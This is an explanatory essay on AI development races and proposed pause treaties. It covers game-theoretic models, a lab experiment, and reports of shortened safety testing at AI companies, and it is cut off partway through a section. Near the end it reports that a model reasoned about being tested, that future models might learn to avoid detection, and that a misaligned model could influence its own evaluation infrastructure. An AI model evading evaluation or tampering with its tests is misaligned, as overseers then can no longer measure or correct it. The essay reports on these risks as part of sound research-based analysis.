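# AI races and failed pause treaties: would an attempt that fails make competition worse?

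## What are AI races and pause treaties, and what counts as failure?

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state speeds up its work on artificial intelligence because it fears that a rival will get ahead. The competitors are a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, and the governments of those two countries. They are racing to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A pause treaty, which does not yet exist, would be an agreement among states to halt that work for a while. Supporters think a treaty could stop a race that nobody can safely win. Critics answer that a failed treaty would leave the race worse than if nobody had tried.

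Much of the fear concerns future AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, from superintelligence, which would be far more capable still. AGI could soon lead to superintelligence if AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was already starting across the industry. If he is right, a lead of a few months could grow into one that the follower, the developer or state trying to catch up, never closes.

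### Companies and states

A company is racing if it spends more, or tests less, because a rival is close, but not if it spends heavily because customers want better models. Talk of a race is much easier to find than proof that fear of a rival changed what anyone did. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, describe an American narrative of a race with China but judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

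A commercial race is a competition between companies for customers and capital. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes one among a few tech companies. A company that loses may go bankrupt, but it does not fear invasion, and a government can pass one law that binds it and its domestic rivals at the same time. An arms race is a competition between states for superior armed forces, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. A state that falls behind fears for its safety, and no higher authority can enforce an agreement between the two sides.

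AI competition only partly resembles an arms race. An essay in Lawfare points out that an AI race has no finish line unless one side conquers a peaceful competitor. Katja Grace, writing in TIME in 2023, saw a larger difference. In a classic arms race, one side could in theory get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which companies did not sell for profit during the Cold War. AI writes software and helps to discover drugs, so members of a treaty restraining it give up more than members of a nuclear treaty.

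The two races intensify each other. Executives cite foreign rivals when they talk about policy. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Governments that fear falling behind then loosen the rules or offer companies help. The Trump administration has promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program to reach AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Looser rules leave companies freer to race one another, and each advance they make can alarm the rival government.

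Domestic and international races are also linked by diffusion, the progress a follower gets from the leader's ideas, publications, models or leaks rather than from its own research. A company that speeds up to beat a domestic competitor therefore also speeds up foreign followers. Amodei concedes something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

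### Pausing, pacing and banning

A pause is an agreed halt to making frontier AI more capable, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. People can keep using existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026) sketches a typical design in which governments cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and restrict research that would undermine the cap. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause in which safety research also continues and the number of chips keeps growing. That growth becomes important if the pause ends badly.

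A cap on computing power, however, is only a partial pause. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better algorithms and training data would keep improving models under the cap. A full pause would also have to cover research, which is harder to count than chips.

Proposals differ most over how a pause should end. The open letter of March 2023, as quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), asked laboratories to stop training their strongest models for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. *Pause For Thought*, an essay about a debate later that year, describes a "surgical" pause, in which the leader waits until dangerous systems are near, then stops for slightly less time than its rival needs to catch up. The leader would need to know how near the danger is and how long its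 lead is, and supporters of the idea admit that they might know neither.

A conditional moratorium ends when a test is met rather than on a set date. The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Such a test would be unusual in a treaty. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization sets the conditions for resuming. He also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

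A permanent ban has no such test. Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combines the two. It would outlaw superintelligence and separately pause advanced development until a federal regulator has rules in place. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which Rendall and colleagues would call AGI.

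Pacing, the mildest option, means slowing frontier development without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, whose essay was the most prominent of the 2026 calls to slow down, says that pacing does not mean ending training, and calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Any of these measures could be unilateral or mutual, and the public argument often confuses the two. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a treaty with China and an opponent keeps replying that America must not pause alone. The supporter protests that almost nobody wants America to pause alone.

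### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two states each choose whether to pause or race. Their choices depend on how they rank the four possible outcomes. The table gives one state's payoffs, where higher is better, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| Result | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10 | 10 |
| It races while the rival pauses | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
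| It pauses while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The middle column comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The right-hand column raises one entry from 2 to 12, purely for illustration.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 12 rather than 10 if the rival pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had paused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains a Nash equilibrium as an outcome where nobody would have gained by changing only their own move, and mutual racing is the only one here. Under these payoffs, a promise to pause would not by itself stop either side from racing. The treaty has to reduce the payoff from cheating to below 10, through inspection and some credible response to violations.

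In the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, each side wants mutual restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. There are two equilibria, one where both sides pause and one where both race. For example, if the rival pauses, pausing is worth 10 to a state and racing is worth 2. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and pausing is worth 0. With these numbers, a state does better to pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above one in nine. If a mutual pause were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to one in two. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that far from perfect verification could be good enough, if the gap in value between mutual restraint and mutual racing is as wide as they believe.

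Some critics of racing argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing believe, then racing is a terrible choice, because a rival might attack to stop the project, the developer might lose control of the system, and whoever commanded it could overturn democracy at home. Skeptics of a moratorium focus on what happens if the United States stops and China continues. They say the United States would lose the contest for supremacy, so racing is the better choice even for a government that knows the danger.

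In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a small difference in estimated risk can decide whether a country builds superintelligence. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States abstains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it had put the Chinese risk below 10%, it would have abstained. In a trust dilemma, a treaty is meant to lower that second estimate, and the worry is that a failed treaty could raise it.

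*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. It varies the size of the leader's lead, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control of it, and finds four possible situations. When both states expect enough harm from losing control, each pauses whatever the other does. When they expect little harm relative to their fear of losing the race, both race, especially if they are nearly level. Between these two situations is the trust dilemma. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it has much to lose and the follower races because it sees an opening, which a table with the same payoffs for both states can't show. All four situations depend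 on how much harm governments expect, which nobody can measure directly.

The security dilemma describes how states come to see each other as threats. John Herz coined the term in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed it in 1978. When a state tries to make itself safer, it makes its neighbors less safe, and their response seems to confirm its original fear. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* stresses that even states with compatible goals can end up competing or at war this way. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) presents a harsher version, closer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which arming is the better choice regardless of what others do. Reassurance might be enough to stop the spiral in the first version, but not in the second.

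Gan's model has features of both games. Each country benefits from mutual restraint but still has an incentive to advance secretly. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even where monitoring could sustain cooperation, so a workable treaty might never come about.

### Four ways to fail

From here on, a "failed treaty" means an attempt at a pause that is never agreed, lacks key members, is secretly broken, or ends before its purpose is met. Each kind of failure could cause harm in a different way.

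If talks collapse before anyone signs, nobody has slowed down or fallen behind as a result. The talks could do damage only by changing expectations, for example if each government comes away more convinced that the other means to race. They might equally produce contacts and inspection methods that a later attempt could use.

If too few countries join a treaty, those that do will fall behind, because they slow down while the rest continue. *Pause For Thought* reprints a list of objections by Nora Belrose, who predicted that the least cautious researchers would move to laboratories in countries outside the pause, and that governments there would invest heavily to leap ahead.

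Secret violation can happen only once the main powers have joined a treaty. The danger is a breakout, in which one party secretly or suddenly resumes forbidden development. The harm depends on the response window, the time the other side has to react before the violator's advantage becomes decisive.

A pause can also end too soon because a member withdraws, a deadline passes or political support gives way. Withdrawal may be legal, and Finke suggests requiring four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center to date. A pause fails if it ends before achieving its purpose, so one that expires on schedule with the safety problems unsolved has still failed. The particular fear is an overhang, meaning unused chips or ideas that build up during the pause and allow unusually fast progress afterwards.

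One kind of failure can lead to another. Belrose expected progress in non-member countries to limit how long members could keep pausing, so a pause that too few countries joined would also end early.

### Failure compared with what?

The relevant comparison for a failed treaty is the no-attempt baseline, meaning what would have happened if nobody had tried to agree a pause. Comparing it with a successful treaty doesn't help a government decide whether to negotiate, because no treaty is certain to work. For example, a pause that collapses after two years is clearly worse than one that lasts ten, but it could be better or worse than two more years of racing, depending on what safety researchers did with the time and how fast development rebounded.

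The baseline, what would happen without an attempt at a treaty, is also uncertain and changes over time. *The Closing Window* warns that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI while they wait, so deciding not to try now may also limit what they can do later. But the absence of a treaty need not mean an all-out race. Companies might limit their own pace, governments might regulate at home, and China might continue to hold back from racing at full speed.

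Supporters of attempting a pause treaty argue that doing nothing risks an arms race. They expect rival governments that cannot know each other's intentions to assume the worst, and competition to weaken safety practices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of several published treaty drafts, also argues that a pause planned for the last safe moment may come too late, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities.

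Those who think a failed attempt is worse than none expect it to slow careful developers but not reckless ones, and to end in a burst of progress. They also doubt that the time would be well spent. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argued that research on aligning AI with human intentions went badly before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose systems to experiment on, and that a pause could bring those conditions back. She also thought that most treaties of this kind fail. David Manheim, who favored a moratorium, replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their goals.

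## Why would competitors choose to take more risk than they want?

Without an attempt at a pause, developers would probably race to some degree, so judging a failed treaty requires knowing how racing creates danger. The prisoner's dilemma explains why two sides might race, but it treats racing as a yes-or-no choice. In practice, developers choose how much to test and how long to wait, so several researchers have modeled caution as an amount that each competitor chooses in response to its rivals. In these models, competitors who all fear a disaster can still make one likely.

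### How a lead pays for safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a number reflecting its skill and resources, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster that would be equally bad for everyone. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

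A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it dislikes that rival winning. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the nearest follower. Call the leader's safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower must drop its own safety level to just below *s* − 0.3, and it would then win with a payoff of about *s* − 0.3. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the follower expects *s* × (1 − enmity). Staying behind is at least as good for the follower as long as

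*s* ≤ lead ÷ enmity.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so in the paper's formula it sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. At enmity 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. At enmity 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

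Both teams would prefer a safer race. With enmity at 0.5, if both took every precaution, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. In equilibrium they get only 0.6 and 0.3. But neither team can reach the safer outcome alone. The follower's safety level of 0.3 puts it exactly level with the leader on score, so the leader would lose if it took any extra precaution. If the leader trusted the follower to be careful and raised its own safety level to 1, the follower could win by cutting its level to just under 0.7. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.7 to the follower, compared with 0.5 for losing.

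A failed treaty could change both the lead and the enmity in the formula. With enmity at 0.5, if a pause that bound only the leader cut its lead from 0.3 to 0.1, its safety level after the pause would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Talks that ended in accusations could raise enmity without changing anyone's lead, while talks that failed amicably could lower enmity, which would make the race somewhat safer.

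### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They treat each team's capability as a random number between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. The table shows the overall probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas with a maximum of 2.

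| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because cutting corners on safety then only slightly improves a team's chance of winning and makes any victory more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams are more careful. The risks weak teams take do limited damage, because a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If all teams know each other's capability, even a very strong team cuts corners when another is close behind.

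The result about information has exceptions, since public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is moderate. With two teams, a maximum capability of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

Adding teams raises the risk whenever capabilities are public or entirely unknown, but can lower it if each team knows only its own capability. For example, with a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team when there are more of them.

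Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that danger rises with the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on it. A rule that slowed every firm would give each of them the lower risk it wants but can't get alone.

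### Luck, and bad information about rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a number called decisiveness sets how reliably the state with the higher score wins. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of the earlier model.

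Luck generally makes a race safer, because states have little reason to cut corners if doing so barely changes their odds of winning. Luck also affects whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close compete harder. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, which is lower when luck matters more. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6.

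They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that buildup. But accurate information from the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, intensified the competition, because it showed the United States that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead. Both cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

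It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as developers become more certain about what works, as happened with the atomic bomb between 1940 and 1942. If AI companies can predict fairly well how much capability another data center will add, their race is more decisive and therefore more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version of the model in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Each state's precautions then partly protect its rival's victory, so it has less reason to take them. When enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows anyone's strength, dividing responsibility for the outcome equally between winner and loser can halve the level of safety both states choose. This version is closer to AI competition, where a company in second place also trains and runs dangerous systems.

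### When does regulation help?

The competitors discussed so far calculate their best moves. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model in which they imitate whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread. In the model, 100 simulated developers race in pairs over many rounds. Safe developers give up some of their payoff each round and move at normal speed. Unsafe ones give up nothing and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. They may also be found out in any round, in which case they earn nothing for that round. A third type starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move.

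Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the final prize is large and near. Two developers who take the same approach share the prize, but if both work unsafely, they reach it in two-thirds of the time and may lose everything. Per unit of time, working unsafely is therefore worth 1.5 × (1 − risk of setback) times as much to them as working safely. As a group, they do better to work safely once the risk is above 33%.

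Regulation helps developers when the risk is between 33% and 78%. In that range they would earn more if everyone worked safely, but an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe work keeps spreading. At a risk of 60%, for instance, developers who all work unsafely earn only 60% of what they would earn if they all worked safely. Below 33% a rule would cost them money, and above 78% they work safely without one. The range is wider with more than two developers in each race, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

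If the prize is very distant, developers compete mostly for the income from each round. Being caught taking risks then has a much larger effect than speed, and safe work spreads even where the risk is small. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in such a race. However, they measure welfare as the average payoff of the developers. They checked setbacks that fall on other participants but left out harm to the public. Counting that harm would make safe work preferable at lower levels of risk. Frontier AI also looks more like the short race than the long one if recursive self-improvement is as close as Amodei believes.

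### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and 340 finished. Each took the role of a company racing against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winners and tied players could then suffer a setback, in which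 they lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

With a 90% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe in a race of average length could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. Players in that group still chose Unsafe 56% of the time from the second round on, the same rate as in the 60% group. The rate in the 10% group was 64%. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60% and that a person's appetite for gambling would predict unsafe choices, but neither prediction held.

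The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if their opponent had done so in the previous round, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 67%. But players may not have been copying their opponents, because the same pattern would appear if some pairs were simply more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allows for such differences, the odds for a player who had just chosen Safe were only about 1.3 times as high after an opponent chose Unsafe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

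The evidence for the paper's title claim, that falling behind itself drives unsafe choices, is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

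The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition made anyone reckless. Its results fit the idea that some people match a competitor's risk-taking even when doing so leaves them worse off. If so, one visible violation of a treaty might set off others.

People playing anonymously for a few pounds are a poor substitute for companies, which have boards, lawyers, safety staff, regulators and reputations. Some of these would restrain a company, but investors might push it to take more risk than any volunteer would. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had it, whereas a rival's AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Language models are not clearly better subjects, because when *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with them, their strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's. Better evidence would have to come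 from AI companies' actual decisions about testing and release dates.

### What if there is more than one winner?

Most of these models have a single winner. If competitors can share the prize, losing is less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with a lead of 0.3, a deal that cut enmity from 1 to 0.3 would be enough to make the leader take every precaution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explores a deal in which firms agree in advance to share the gains from transformative AI. If they sign before a clear leader emerges, the clause can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off. Timing matters because a firm that already expects to win has less to gain from sharing.

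If several labs can win the race, each may also be able to cause a catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons for a lab to go too fast. Speed improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and it ignores what its rivals would lose in a catastrophe it caused. In Gan's starting scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common speed limit chosen to maximize the labs' joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

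The contest's share of that difference in risk depends on which of the two reasons is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the share is 65% if full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if the chance is 25%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose the assumed speed, so the model can't be used to determine whether real labs are racing for the prize.

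In the same model, labs would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, provided each published every discovery immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and incompletely, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. A policy that eased the race among American companies could therefore help Chinese companies catch up, shrinking the lead that gives American companies time to work on safety.

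### What if safety does not always cost speed?

Spending a month testing a finished model delays its release. But customers pay for systems that follow instructions and don't fail, and some safety research helps developers build them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites liability and the benefits of reliable systems as reasons competition need not reduce safety.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can easily include this. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, the follower has to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and the leader can keep twice as much. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If safety didn't reduce speed at all, nobody would have a reason to skimp on it. Research into precautions that slow developers less therefore reduces the danger of a race even if no treaty is ever signed, and a pause that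 produced such research would leave some benefit even if it collapsed.

Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may let its rivals experiment first and learn from the results. But the advantage of being first to market can make it deploy too early. It is more likely to rush when the firms' technologies are similar, which is worrying for frontier AI to the extent that the leading models rest on the same methods.

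### What if players can drop out, or change their minds?

In the simplest models, the competitors are fixed and each chooses its level of safety once. In reality, some may never take part. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Counting a distant follower as a full competitor may therefore overstate the threat it poses. A treaty that let it catch up could make it a real threat.

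Competitors also differ in how many others they face. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) reran Han and colleagues' model on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe work became much less common, and there was less need for regulation. Giving every developer the same small number of connections made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the inequality. This suggests that a regulator could reduce unsafe work considerably by influencing a few well-connected companies. However, the simulations used networks of up to about a thousand developers, while only a handful of companies build frontier AI.

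The most important change is to let competitors adjust their speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, while the safe level of capability rises at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below that level, but once either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

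If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without any government. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the trust dilemma and the middle case of Roussel and colleagues' model. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but the firms may still race if the risk is low enough, even when the safe level rises almost as fast as they can build.

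In this model, firms need to see what their rivals are doing. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information usually adds to the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that keep adjusting can also use it to check that a rival is holding back, and respond if it isn't. Inspections under a pause treaty would help rivals do this while the treaty lasted. But if the treaty collapsed after inspectors had shown two hostile rivals to be almost level, that knowledge could make both cut more corners in the race that followed.

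## Has competition shortened testing and hastened releases at AI companies?

The models predict that a company with a close rival will take fewer precautions than it would like. Real companies make a similar choice when they decide how long to test a new AI model and when to release it. Between 2023 and August 2026, as competition grew, some tested for less time and weakened their promises to stop. In a few cases, the companies or their staff named competitors as a reason.

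### What a delay costs

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in September 2026 that new models drive its revenue, and that a company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay among the leaders, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Anthropic's sales also depend on how its models compare with competitors'. Its revenue grew by less than 50% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow for the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

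Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If an extra week of testing lost it 5% of that week's sales (a hypothetical figure), the delay would cost about $64 million, and more if customers who switched to a rival stayed there.

Investors watch releases too, because a company's valuation can change with each one. When Anthropic confidentially filed to go public in June 2026, Fortune (2026) took it as a sign that the company meant to go public before OpenAI. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, and must pay for much of it whether or not it uses the chips. Skilled researchers are expensive, and Wang and Soni report that Anthropic has to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. Public rankings of models show customers, investors and potential recruits who is ahead.

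Much of this pressure would exist without any rival, since a monopolist with the same costs would also want new products to sell. Rivals make waiting more expensive because customers can switch to them.

### From six months to a few days

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it warned that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up AI development. It called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. It also asked forecasters with good track records how to reduce the risk. They predicted that a quieter launch would help, as would waiting another six months, but OpenAI did not delay the launch further.

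On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who said that this was a time for more caution, not less.

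This is the most direct public evidence that competition shortened testing, because people close to the work said it did. But all these articles repeat a single newspaper report, and testers may not know why executives chose a release date.

The contrast with GPT-4 is also smaller than it looks, because the six months covered all of OpenAI's safety work before the launch, while the "days" were the time particular testers got.

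| Model | Release | Whose time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI, for all its safety work | 6 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some staff and outside testers | Days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The last three rows come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection by miclchen. METR is a nonprofit that tests what models can do on their own, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Only the two METR rows have the same tester, and the testing time fell from three weeks for GPT-5 to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a programming model built on an existing generation of models, so it may have needed less testing than GPT-5.

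GPT-5 shows a different problem, the short time between test results and release. METR received its first version of the model on July 10, 2025 and had preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, which left only six days to fix anything serious that METR found. METR's three weeks of testing also covered only some of the risks, because it did not assess the model's alignment or the ways people might misuse it.

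Longer tests would not necessarily have found more. When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it saw the model reason about being tested. METR (2026) warned that if future models appeared much better behaved, they might only have learned to avoid detection, and that ruling this out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. A week of testing with such access could reveal more than a month without it, so the length of testing is only a rough measure of a company's caution.

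### Hurried work and missing documents

The safety document that accompanied Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 has a section on the integrity of Anthropic's tests "under time pressure". Anthropic's staff had used the model to debug the software they were using to test it. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that "a misaligned model", meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

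In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reviewed the same document and wrote that Anthropic was releasing models only a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days to test them. He had previously criticized OpenAI for very short testing periods. He thought he would probably have supported releasing Opus 4.6 if Anthropic had tested it properly.

Critics also objected in April 2025 when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. OpenAI may have skipped the report out of haste, or because the model fell outside its policy, which covers frontier models and updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability.

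A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against dangers such as people using a model to build weapons. In 2023 the company had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before reaching ASL-3. Obsolete found in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had set the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

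Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have made the change to allow the launch, but its stated reason was that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk at that level. Its explanation did not mention competitors.

### Promises that depend on rivals

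Companies mention competitors in their policies on when to hold back a model. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, says that if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The company would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

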